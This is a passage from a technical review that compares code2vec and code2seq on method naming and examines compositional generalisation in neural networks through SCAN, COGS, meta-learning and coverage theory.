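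This result depends heavily on how much preceding code each model receives. The BPE model was limited to 512 tokens, which cover about 900 bytes of code, and the figures above are for both models receiving the same 900 bytes. When each could use its own maximum, the byte-level model received about twice as much code and did slightly better. When Maliyawala and Lisal gave the BPE model a longer input than any it had received in training, its result worsened to 0.843. They also trained only one model of each kind, at one size, so their comparison is weak evidence about the two designs in general.

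Bits per byte may also predict programming ability poorly. *TokEval* reports that a model with a BPE tokenizer learned from code needed fewer bits per byte on code than one with a tokenizer learned from English (0.380 against 0.399), but solved 1.6% of the short Python problems in the MBPP benchmark, against 6.4%. With another type of tokenizer, models solved 1.6% or 21.6% of the problems, depending on whether tokens could cross a certain kind of boundary in the text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) analyses 231 models from the same research and finds only weak correlations between bits per byte and task scores, including those on MBPP.

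In a larger comparison, *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that byte-level transformers predicted text better than subword transformers with the same number of parameters, but worse with the same amount of computation. A byte-level model uses much of its computation to predict letters that are almost certain, like the last three in `getCategory`. The byte-level models were far better at manipulating the spelling of words. At a billion parameters, they got 99.6% correct, against 76.4% for the subword models. They also had extra learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, so they still used a table of units larger than a byte.

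The best evidence on code comes from *Bolmo* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter byte-level model converted from the subword model Olmo 3. It scored higher on code than any other publicly known byte-level model of about its size, and its overall results came close to those of Olmo 3. This suggests that a model of this size can give up subwords without losing much. But the scores don't separate new names from familiar ones, and one would expect bytes to help most with new names.

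## What the comparison of code2vec with code2seq shows

Code2vec and code2seq predict method names from much the same input, so comparing their scores was an early test of whether building representations from smaller parts helps with unfamiliar code. Code2seq scored higher in every comparison its designers published. It is harder to say how much of its lead came from syntactic patterns missing from code2vec's table, because the two models also treat names differently.

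### The published scores

Alon and colleagues trained both models on three collections of Java projects, each split by project. Java-small has about 700,000 methods from 11 projects, Java-med about 4 million from 1,000, and Java-large about 16 million from 9,500. They also trained code2seq on code2vec's original data, which was split by file. Both models are long out of date, so the gap between them now matters more than their scores.

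| Data | Split by | Code2vec F1 | Code2seq F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | project | 18.6 | 43.0 | 24.4 |
| Java-med | project | 32.5 | 53.2 | 20.7 |
| Java-large | project | 42.7 | 59.2 | 16.5 |
| Code2vec's data | file | 58.4 | 66.6 | 8.2 |

Unseen paths would explain why the gap between code2vec and code2seq shrinks with a larger training set and with a split by file. A larger training set puts more paths into code2vec's table and gives each row more examples to learn from. A split by file adds training paths from other files in the test projects. Code2seq doesn't store paths, so it has less to gain from either change.

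Names would produce the same pattern, though, because code2vec's tables of identifiers and method names fill up in the same way.

The gap between code2vec and code2seq may also shrink because weaker models have more room to improve. Alon and colleagues trained an LSTM that reads code as plain text, and code2seq's lead over it fell from 7.8 points on Java-small to 4.0 on Java-large. That lead shrank proportionally more than the lead over code2vec, and paths missing from the vocabulary can't explain the drop because the LSTM doesn't use paths.

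Rabin and colleagues didn't reproduce the trend when they retrained code2vec on the same three collections. Their scores were 25.0, 35.8 and 37.7 for code2vec and 42.2, 53.3 and 59.2 for code2seq, so the gap grows slightly with more data, from 17 points to 22. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) say they let each model go through the data up to 100 times and kept the best version, so code2vec's low score on Java-large is probably not due to stopping too early.

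The growing gap isn't reliable either. The code2seq result on Java-large may not come from a new training run, because it matches the published precision, recall and F1 to two decimal places even though Rabin and colleagues list 46,000 fewer test methods. Java-small has only one test project, Hadoop, and its quirks could easily shift a score by a few points. In both sets of results, however, code2seq scores at least 16 points higher than code2vec on new projects.

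Readers can miss this lead if they compare scores from different datasets. One table in *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) makes the models look almost equal because it lists code2vec's 58.40 on the easier split by file alongside code2seq's 59.19 on a split by project.

### What an overlap between projects is worth

Nie and colleagues measured the effect of the split directly. They trained each model once on 50,879 methods, some of them from the test projects, and once on the same number of methods from other projects only. They then tested both versions on naming the same 3,344 methods, none of which was an exact copy of a training method.

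| Training data | Code2vec F1 | Code2seq F1 | Code2vec, exact name | Code2seq, exact name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test projects | 57.9 | 46.5 | 42.7% | 17.6% |
| Other projects only | 16.7 | 33.0 | 6.5% | 7.6% |

When the test projects were left out of the training data, code2vec lost 41 points and code2seq lost 13.5, reversing their order. Nie and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the models output names. Code2vec picks a whole name from its training data, which works well when the test methods have similar names. Suppose twenty classes in a project each have a method called `writeToParcelBuffer`. Code2vec can choose that name in one step, while code2seq has to predict four words correctly in sequence.

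This explanation fits the exact matches, where code2vec was more than twice as successful as code2seq on familiar projects but no better on new ones. But the twenty methods probably also have similar bodies, so training on some of them supplies the right paths as well as the right name, and the experiment doesn't vary the two separately.

It also conflicts with the result on code2vec's original data, where code2seq led by eight points even though the projects overlapped. Nie and colleagues trained on less than 0.4% as many methods, which may be too few for code2seq to learn to compose names well. They also shuffled individual methods instead of files, so a test method's closest neighbours could be in the training set, which makes looking up a whole name even more effective.

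Whether a model had trained on the same project mattered much more than the age of the code. In another comparison on a shared set of 2,211 methods, Nie and colleagues trained the models on methods from before 2019 and tested them on methods from 2020 in the same projects. Code2vec scored 53.9 and code2seq scored 40.6. When trained only on other projects, they scored 13.0 and 28.8 on the same methods. Code2vec's closed tables apparently did not limit it much on new methods in established projects.

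A model that builds its output from words can still do much worse on projects it wasn't trained on. Nie and colleagues also tested a transformer that writes comments word by word. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the programmer's own comment, fell from 58.1 to 14.1 when the training data came only from other projects.

#### Copied files

Some of the benefit of overlapping projects comes from copied code. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) counted files as near-copies if they shared most of their names and literal values, even if comments or small details differed. He estimated that with a random split by file, 24.1% of Java-large's test files would have a near-copy in the training set. With the split by project, the figure was 8.9%.

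He then trained code2vec on Java-large with the files shuffled. Its F1 was 51.0 when the test set included near-copies of training files and 44.7 when it didn't, so the copies added about six points. The 44.7 is close to the 42.7 that code2vec achieved with a split by project, but this is weak evidence that copied files explain most of the difference between the two kinds of split. Allamanis trained on only about half of the files, which probably lowered his scores, and the 42.7 includes some copies too. After removing exact copies, Nie and colleagues found a far larger effect of the split, and removing near-copies as well didn't change their main findings.

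Allamanis didn't test code2seq, so it isn't clear how much duplicates affect the gap between the models, but they may well favour code2vec. In his experiments with a small language model, versions with longer vectors benefited more from duplicates, presumably because they could memorize more of them, and code2vec has about ten times as many parameters as code2seq. Duplicates also raised the language model's accuracy more on names (from 8.6% to 17.7%) than on all tokens (from 49.1% to 55.1%).

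#### Local conventions

Projects also have their own vocabulary and naming habits. In *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022) took models trained on many projects and trained them further on one project's existing methods. They removed duplicates and tested the models on methods added to the project later. All three models improved, including code2seq. The strongest, a transformer that also uses the syntax tree, raised its F1 by more than 15%. That transformer did about as well when trained from scratch on a single project as it did after training on more than 15 million functions from elsewhere.

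Code2seq has no separate row for each path, so its improvement can't come from new rows for the project's paths. At least part of what a model gains from a familiar project must have other causes, such as learning which words the project's programmers like to use.

### Which part of code2seq makes the difference?

Code2seq differs from code2vec in its path encoder, its splitting of names and its decoder. To measure how much each part contributes, Alon and colleagues removed or changed one part of code2seq at a time, retrained the model, and tested it on the Java-med validation data.

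| Version of code2seq | Precision | Recall | F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 60.67 | 47.41 | 53.23 | |
| No path nodes, only the names at the two ends | 55.51 | 43.11 | 48.53 | −4.70 |
| No decoder, one label for each whole name | 47.99 | 28.96 | 36.12 | −17.11 |
| No splitting of names in the code | 48.53 | 34.80 | 40.53 | −12.70 |
| No names, only path nodes | 33.78 | 21.23 | 26.07 | −27.16 |
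| No attention while writing the name | 57.00 | 41.89 | 48.29 | −4.94 |
| Same sample of paths throughout training | 59.08 | 44.07 | 50.49 | −2.74 |

Without its decoder, code2seq scored 36.1, not far above the 32.5 that code2vec scored on Java-med's test set. Without name splitting it scored 40.5, so how the model handles names seems to account for most of its lead. But the separate contributions can't simply be added up, because the losses from removing the decoder, the name splitting and the path nodes total 34.5 points, while the whole gap between the models on Java-med is 20.7. Some of these parts must make up for one another's absence, or matter more in code2seq than they would in code2vec.

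The code2seq ablation doesn't include the experiment that would test the claim about unseen paths, which is to take the path vectors from a table, as code2vec does, and keep the rest of the model the same. The closest ablation removes the path nodes altogether, which lowers the score by 4.7 points. A table of stored paths should usually be at least as good as no path information, so replacing the LSTMs with a table would probably lower the score by zero to five points. The loss could be larger if poorly trained vectors for rare paths misled the model.

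This rough limit applies only to the average. A method whose paths are mostly new could lose much more, and an experiment to detect this would need to report such methods separately. The version without path nodes still uses the tree a little, because the tree determines which pairs of names are close enough to include.

Alon and colleagues hid the paths from a code2vec model that had already learned to rely on them, and it lost 17.8 points. The version of code2seq without path nodes could learn during training to make better use of the names. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that paths are far more important to code2vec, and only the code2seq result helps to compare designs.

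The last row of the table shows that code2seq gains 2.7 points by drawing a new random sample of paths from each method on every pass through the training data. Niu and colleagues object that random sampling makes both code2vec and code2seq unstable. Sampling could raise the average score and still have this effect, since a method's predicted name may depend on which paths the model draws.

Plain-text models provide more evidence that names matter most. The next table gives their F1 scores, and a tree LSTM's, in the same experiments as the first table.

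| Model | Java-small | Java-med | Java-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec | 18.6 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Text LSTM, whole names | 25.0 | 37.3 | 45.7 |
| Text LSTM, split names | 35.2 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| Tree LSTM, split names | 35.5 | 46.7 | 53.6 |
| Text transformer, split names | 31.4 | 41.2 | 48.1 |
| Code2seq | 43.0 | 53.2 | 59.2 |

An LSTM that used no syntax tree beat code2vec on all three collections, even when it treated each name in the code as a single unit. Splitting the names added about ten points, and the LSTM then closed between two thirds and three quarters of the gap between code2vec and code2seq. However, it had 134 million parameters, compared with code2seq's 37 million.

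The tree LSTM can also represent new arrangements of known nodes, but it did no better overall than the text LSTM with split names, so this ability was evidently not enough to give it an advantage. Code2seq's paths seem to help, since the model beat the text LSTM by four to eight points with far fewer parameters. But its ablation suggests that much of this gain comes from pairing names that are close in the tree. Without path nodes, code2seq still scored 48.5 on the validation data, about the same as the text LSTM on the test data.

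### The same method, written differently

A more direct way to look for problems with unfamiliar structure is to rewrite a method without changing what it does. Rabin and colleagues made 2.8 million such variants of the test methods in the three Java collections, changing one place at a time. They tested code2vec, code2seq and a gated graph neural network with a decoder that generates names word by word. The percentages show how often the predicted name changed, averaged over the three collections and weighted by the number of variants in each.

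| Change to the method | Variants | Code2vec | Code2seq | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 1,810,896 | 45% | 48% | 33% |
| Add an unused statement | 766,974 | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Swap two independent statements | 128,853 | 65% | 43% | 29% |
| Turn a `for` loop into `while`, or the reverse | 78,358 | 52% | 44% | 33% |
| Reverse a true-or-false variable | 22,466 | 49% | 49% | 33% |
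| Replace `switch` with `if` | 15,263 | 38% | 33% | 45% |

Code2seq was more stable than code2vec when the order of statements or the type of loop changed, but the graph network was even more stable. Its data-flow edges may help, since swapping two independent statements does not change the method's data flow.

Renaming a variable changes only names at the ends of paths, not the paths themselves, so code2seq's path encoder offers no advantage there. In one example, Rabin and colleagues renamed a parameter from `other` to `var0`, and code2vec's prediction changed from the correct `compareTo` to `getCount`. Some changes in prediction are reasonable, because `var0` carries less information than `other` and a programmer would also find the method a little harder to recognize. Rabin and colleagues mention work by Compton and colleagues in which disguising variable names made a model less dependent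 on them.

#### What counts as a change

The measure counts any change in the predicted name, even from one wrong name to another, and a change from `countLines` to `countAllLines` counts as much as a change from `countLines` to `deleteUser`. A model that predicted `get` for every method would therefore have a perfect score of 0%. The measure also puts a model with more possible outputs at a disadvantage, because it has more slightly different names to switch between. Code2seq may switch between several new combinations of words while code2vec keeps returning the one similar name in its table.

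In the groups of test methods eligible for each rewrite, the models' initial predictions were wrong 2.8 times as often as they were right, and the wrong predictions were much less stable. It is therefore fairer to compare the models only on predictions that were originally correct, and there code2vec and code2seq are close. A rewrite made a correct prediction wrong in 23% of cases for code2vec and 20% for code2seq, compared with less than 5% for the graph network.

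Rabin and colleagues also break down the outcomes by kind of change, so one can calculate how often changing the loop turned a correct name into a wrong one.

| Training data | Code2vec | Code2seq | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 28% | 15% | 5% |
| Java-med | 25% | 18% | 5% |
| Java-large | 13% | 12% | 2% |

This is probably the study's best evidence that storing paths whole makes predictions less reliable when those paths are rare. When trained on the small Java-small collection, code2vec loses correct predictions about twice as often as code2seq. When trained on 16 million methods, code2vec should have well-trained rows for the common paths through both kinds of loop, and the difference between the models nearly disappears. But the Java-small figure for code2vec is based on only about 130 correct predictions, and the test methods come from different projects in each collection.

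When statements were swapped, however, the share of correct predictions that code2vec lost rose from 23% on Java-small to 37% on Java-large, whereas code2seq's fell from 24% to 14%. If missing or rare paths were the only problem, more data should have helped code2vec here as well. It may not have helped because programmers nearly always write certain statements in the same order, so even a huge collection contains few examples of the reversed paths.

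Both models had more difficulty with methods that contain many loops. In methods with at least four loops, Rabin and colleagues replaced a quarter of them at once. On Java-large, this changed code2vec's prediction in 80% of cases, code2seq's in 56%, and the graph network's in 26%. Methods this long are unusual, but they are also where rewriting a few loops can change many paths.

#### Stable but wrong

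A stable prediction isn't necessarily a good one. An unused statement can be added to practically every method, so the F1 scores before and after this change cover almost the same test set. On Java-large, code2vec's F1 fell from 37.7 to 36.3 and code2seq's from 59.2 to 56.6. The graph network's fell from 55.2 to 36.1, even though it kept about 95% of the names it had originally got exactly right. Either its wrong names became much worse, or Rabin and colleagues calculated the two scores differently. In any case, code2seq produced better names than the graph network after the statement was added, even though its predictions changed about as often.

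For the other rewrites, comparing F1 with the original test score is misleading. Variable renaming, for example, produces one variant for each variable, so a method with ten variables appears ten times. Long methods, which tend to be harder to name, therefore have much more weight in the rewritten data than in the original test set.

### Other tasks

Alon and colleagues hoped that code2vec's vectors would be useful beyond predicting method names, such as for finding similar programs. Code2vec produces vectors for individual names and for whole methods, and either kind could be reused. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that Kang and colleagues found that the vectors for names may not carry over to writing comments, identifying a program's author, or detecting *code clones* (pieces of code that do the same thing).

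Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, argue that this isn't quite a fair test, because code2vec learns its name vectors together with the surrounding structure, and those vectors may not work well without it. They compared vectors for whole programs instead, training a new version of each model for every task. Their results therefore show how well the designs suit other tasks, not whether vectors learned from method names can be reused.

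The study by Han and colleagues also comes closest to testing the two path encoders on their own. They left out code2seq's decoder and gave both models the same kind of attention, which combines the path vectors into a single vector for the program.

| Task | Measure | Code2vec | Code2seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which of 104 problems a C program solves | Accuracy | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| Detect clones in Java | F1 | 0.870 | 0.896 |
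| Detect clones in C | F1 | 0.668 | 0.249 |
| Find the Java code that matches a description | Correct code in top ten | 39.5% | 72.7% |

Code2vec did better than code2seq on both tasks with C programs. Stored paths may suit the first task particularly well because the training data contain about 300 solutions to each problem and the test programs solve the same problems, so typical paths should recur often enough for their rows to be well trained. In C clone detection, code2seq had a precision of 0.852 but found only 14.6% of the clones.

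Code2seq's strongest result is its big lead in code search, which Han and colleagues attribute to the nodes inside the paths. However, the graph network and another model that use the nodes individually found the right code in only 44% and 41% of searches, hardly more than code2vec. An LSTM that processed the code as text found it in 60%.

Several of these numbers may also reflect training problems. Each search had 999 candidates, so a random ranking would put the right one in the top ten about 1% of the time. Two of the tree-based models scored 0.75% and 1.32%, which means they had learned practically nothing about this task. A transformer with an F1 of 0.940 on Java clones scored only 0.410 on C clones. With results this erratic, a gap between two models on one task is weak evidence about their designs.

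Even here, the models differ in more than the path encoder. For Java clone detection, code2vec's tables held 43,343 names and 28,763 paths, while code2seq's held 20,659 words and 178 nodes, so the models also differed in how they split names. In code search, Han and colleagues seem to have split names for all models, which would make that comparison cleaner. But they don't report how many paths in the test programs were missing from code2vec's table, so code2seq's advantage could have come from unseen paths or from better use of familiar ones.

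## Why a model that can express a new combination may still get it wrong

The experiments with code2vec and code2seq don't settle whether a model that builds vectors from nodes handles unseen paths correctly. There is a simple argument that it should, and it applies to any compositional encoding:

1. All the parts of the new structure occurred in training.
2. The encoder can compute a representation for every arrangement of those parts.
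3. Training has made the composing rule correct for this arrangement too.
4. So the model's output for the new structure will be correct.

Anyone with the training data can check the first premise, and the second follows from the model's formulas. Only the third is in dispute. Training adjusts the composing rule until its outputs are right for the arrangements in the training data, but many different rules can meet that condition and still produce different outputs for every other arrangement.

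### Three examples and many rules

Suppose an input has two parts, each with two possible values, and the training data contain three of the four combinations.

| | Second part is 0 | Second part is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First part is 0 | 1 | 4 |
| First part is 1 | 3 | ? |

Changing the first part raises the output from 1 to 3, and changing the second raises it from 1 to 4. If these effects add, the missing output, with both parts changed, is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If they multiply, it is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. Both rules are simple and compositional, and both fit the training data perfectly.

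A more general rule includes a term for the interaction between the two parts, x and y:

f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + cxy

In all three training examples x or y is 0, so c has no effect on the output. For the new combination, the rule predicts 6 if c is 0, 12 if c is 6, and −100 if c is −106. Standard training changes a number only when that reduces the error on the training data, so c keeps the random value it started with.

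In a real network, many combinations share the same weights, so training also affects the predictions for unseen combinations. Training may well push those predictions towards the right answer, but the training objective doesn't require this.

Designers could force the answer 6 by removing the interaction term, but such a restriction helps only if they know what kind of rule the task needs. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, a theoretical paper from 2024, analyses models whose output is a sum of one value per part. These models generalise perfectly on additive tasks, but on other tasks they can't fit the training data. Suppose the output should be 1 if the two parts are equal and 0 if they differ. Under an additive rule, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but here the totals are 2 and 0. A model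 of code constantly has to decide whether two names are the same, so a purely additive rule wouldn't work for it.

### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people's ability to understand some sentences is tied to their ability to understand others, which they called *systematicity*. In their standard example, given in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even without having heard it. Systematicity is easy to explain if the mind applies the same rules to the same symbols in both cases.

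According to *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), they argued that nothing in the design of a network that learns by association guarantees this behavior. They didn't claim that a neural network could never behave this way.

One reply is that a network can represent structure without storing the parts separately. Many researchers have explored this idea, as *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) notes. Suppose a network stores the pair (5, 3) as its sum and difference, (8, 2). Neither 5 nor 3 appears in the stored pair, but a later layer can recover 5 by adding the stored numbers and halving the result, and 3 by subtracting and halving. Similarly, code2seq's path vector has no numbers reserved for the For node, but that alone is no reason to think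 the model can't use the node.

The reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn establishes that a network can compose. They wanted a guarantee that it would compose correctly, and the reply doesn't explain why training would produce such a network.

### SCAN: a new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this question experimentally with SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The language uses 13 words and six actions.

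They trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the best configuration's accuracy for each split, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
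| "turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | "turn left" within longer commands | 90.3% |
| "jump" only by itself, other commands in full | "jump" within longer commands | 1.2% |

When the commands were split at random, one network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of them. But most of the novelty in such a split comes from joining familiar commands with "and" or "after". Every conjunction-free command that occurred in the test set also occurred in a training set of just 2% of the commands, either alone or as part of a longer command.

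The networks failed on longer sequences partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

Comparing "turn left" with "jump" is more informative, because both commands appeared in training only by themselves. The action LTURN also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks were often trained to produce it in longer sequences. JUMP occurred only in the output for "jump". In one network, the vector for "run" was close to the vectors for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. The nearest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had a vector for "jump" but evidently hadn't learned to treat it as another verb.

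A single example may be poor evidence that "jump" works like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With eight such commands, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn to use the verb, but they needed far more examples than a learner who already knew what "twice" means would need.

A network with a good score could still make strange errors. One that was about 90% accurate on "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

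*Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 response to Lake and Baroni, argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues describe a follow-up by Loula and colleagues that kept arrangements such as "jump around right" out of training, but used only words that the networks knew well from other combinations. The networks still didn't generalise systematically. Convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no rule either.

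### COGS: new words and new structures

Kim and Linzen designed COGS to be closer to natural language. A model has to translate an English sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning that x₁ is a cat and is the one smiling in the event x₂. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps, and the generalisation set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap.

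Eighteen of these cases are *lexical*. They put a known word in a known structure where it never appeared in training. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but is an object in the test. The other three cases are *structural*. One uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, when in training they occur only as objects. The other two nest phrases or clauses to depths of three to twelve, when the training data go no deeper than two.

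All the models scored between 96% and 99% on ordinary test sentences. On the generalisation set, a transformer scored 35%, a one-directional LSTM 32%, and a bidirectional LSTM 16%. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. If the transformer got essentially none of those right, it must have averaged about 41% on the lexical cases (35 × 21 / 18).

In code, a lexical gap is like a known variable name in an unfamiliar position in a known kind of loop. A structural gap is like a known kind of expression in a position where it never occurred in training. Code2seq's path encoder is meant to help with structural gaps, which were by far the harder kind for the models that Kim and Linzen tested.

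In the deeper sentences, 90.3% of the errors came from ending the formula too early. Only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong variable numbers, so the errors weren't just due to long sentences needing variable numbers the model had rarely produced. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Adding more examples of the held-out words helped only with the lexical gaps.

### Later scores, and whether the tests were fair

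Researchers have since solved much of both benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), which reviews this work, notes that several approaches achieve near-perfect accuracy, but need either extra artificial training data or drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond these tests. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) is an early example of changing the architecture, and its model did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

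MIRAGE, a more recent system, gets 99.59% of SCAN right without training on it, but it receives a specification of the grammar (*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, 2025). It therefore doesn't have to infer the composing rule from examples, which removes most of the uncertainty in the third premise. In the same experiments, ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new templates.

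Making pretrained models larger did not solve this problem at first. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones at such translation tasks, and sometimes did worse.

Some of the difficulty of COGS also came from its output format. In the training data, a phrase like "on the plate" never comes first in the formula and never involves the variable with the lowest number. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that such details, which have nothing to do with meaning, strongly affect the scores. Adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order raised accuracy on subjects that have a modifier from 0% to 20.5%.

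Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that the number of kinds of structure in the training data is a bigger factor. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, and they suspected that this lack of variety was why models did badly on new structures. They added more kinds of structure step by step, without ever showing the models a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject.

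| Added to the training data, on top of the previous rows | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing except more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

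The verb tenses serve as a check because they make the data more varied without adding noun phrases. They made little difference. The accuracies in the middle of the table had standard deviations of up to 18 points across training runs, but the trend is clear. In 120 variants of SCAN, accuracy on new verbs and new structures improved about equally when the training data contained many others of the same type. So the near-zero scores on structural gaps weren't a fixed limit of transformers.

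Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set is fair only if it includes every function in the grammar with every kind of argument that function will have to take. By that standard COGS is unfair, and so is the example with the missing fourth output, since the training data don't determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict, because people easily understand sentences whose subject has a form they have never encountered.

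The fairness of a test matters when someone uses a low score to criticise an architecture. But an unfair case is just as much of a problem for a programmer whose code contains a new arrangement, because the model may still produce the wrong output.

### Practising composition

In *meta-learning*, a model trains on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. In Lake and Baroni's 2023 version, each problem is an invented language with its own grammar. The model sees example phrases translated into sequences of colours, and has to translate new phrases without any change to its weights. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, such methods took transformers above 70% on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS.

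Willkomm and colleagues retrained the 2023 model and confirmed its high accuracy, with 95.2% on new phrases. They also found that 178 of the 200 test grammars used a set of three rule forms that had occurred together in training, and only one contained a form that hadn't occurred at all, so the model mostly had to fit new words into familiar patterns.

Willkomm and colleagues' most informative test uses two rules, one that swaps its two arguments and one that leaves them in order. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining two of them. When a phrase applied the swapping rule, then the order-preserving rule, then the swapping rule again, the transformer never gave the right answer. When asked about the inner part and the outer step separately, it got both right in at least 98.8% of cases. It also handled phrases of the same length that used only the swapping rule. In about 80%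 of cases, it gave the answer to the mixed phrase that would have been right if all three steps were swaps.

This is a clear failure of the third premise, because the parts are familiar, the phrase is no longer than those in training, and the model answers correctly about each part. Adding such three-step phrases to the training data might well fix the errors on them, but Willkomm and colleagues point out that this would give the model one more practised structure, not the ability to derive structures it hasn't practised. They leave open whether a much wider range of training languages would remove the failure or just move it elsewhere.

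### Coverage and scale

Redhardt and colleagues are more optimistic. They wanted to know when an ordinary network, with no special architecture for composition, generalises to new combinations. Their tasks come from an artificial system that has M modules, each a grid of weights Θₖ, and combines up to K of them:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here zₖ is the strength of module k, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is another grid of weights that all tasks share. A second network learns to predict f(x) from x and a description of which modules to combine. The researchers leave some combinations out of training and test the network on them.

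With 16 modules and three per task, the network's predictions for the held-out combinations had an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The network did about equally well whether the task was described by a list of numbers, a sentence, or a set of examples. Larger networks generalised better, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

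The main theorem is that, for any permitted error ε, some network with on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons comes within ε of the correct output for every combination. It assumes that the weights and inputs are bounded and that the strengths add up to at most 1. With six modules per task, going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of module sets from 8,008 to 906,192 but at most roughly doubles the neurons needed. Memorising every combination therefore comes to require far more neurons than composing them.

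The theorem guarantees that a correct network exists, which supports the second premise. It doesn't guarantee that training finds one, and Redhardt and colleagues call this an open question. Their experiments suggest that training often does for tasks of this kind, perhaps because networks tend towards simple solutions.

Even in this favorable setting, the training data must meet two conditions. Every module has to occur, and the modules have to be connected, meaning that no group of them appears only in isolation from the others. To see why the second condition matters, suppose the hidden layer has two neurons and the output is the sum of their values after ReLU. Module A has weights 1 and −1, and module B has −1 and 1. Each module alone outputs |x|, but together their weights cancel and the output is 0. If A's weights were −1 and 1 instead, A alone would still output |x|, but A and B together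 would output 2|x|. Training data that showed each module only alone, even for every possible x, therefore wouldn't determine whether the combination should output 0 or 2|x|.

Generalisation got worse when Redhardt and colleagues violated either condition. It also got worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that, for images, the variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the amount of data. They also proved that if a model represents each concept as an additive component, it can generalise perfectly from few combinations, much as three of the four outputs were enough for the additive rule.

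These results are hard to apply to real code. Redhardt and colleagues could check the conditions because they built the system that produced their data, but they note that the process underlying real data is mostly unknown.

### Learning by substitution

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model can generalize just by exchanging fragments that behave alike. If a model sees `list.isEmpty()` and `list.size() == 0` in the same contexts and the outputs always match, it can treat the two as interchangeable. It can then predict the output for a new program that contains one of them from a known program that differs only in containing the other. Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the outputs agree in all of them. The *k-coverage*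 of a training set is the set of all inputs that can be reached from a training example by exchanging functionally k-equivalent fragments.

Their simplest task has two steps. The input is three symbols, and the output is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. Because the tables are random, there is no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit, and exchanging pairs with the same intermediate result is practically the only way to generalise. The model sees only the final output.

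Chang and colleagues proved how many random training examples a learner needs if it generalises only within the k-coverage. With n different symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as nᶜ, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The value of c is 2 if one shared context is enough evidence and 2.25 if the learner needs two. When c is 2.25, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

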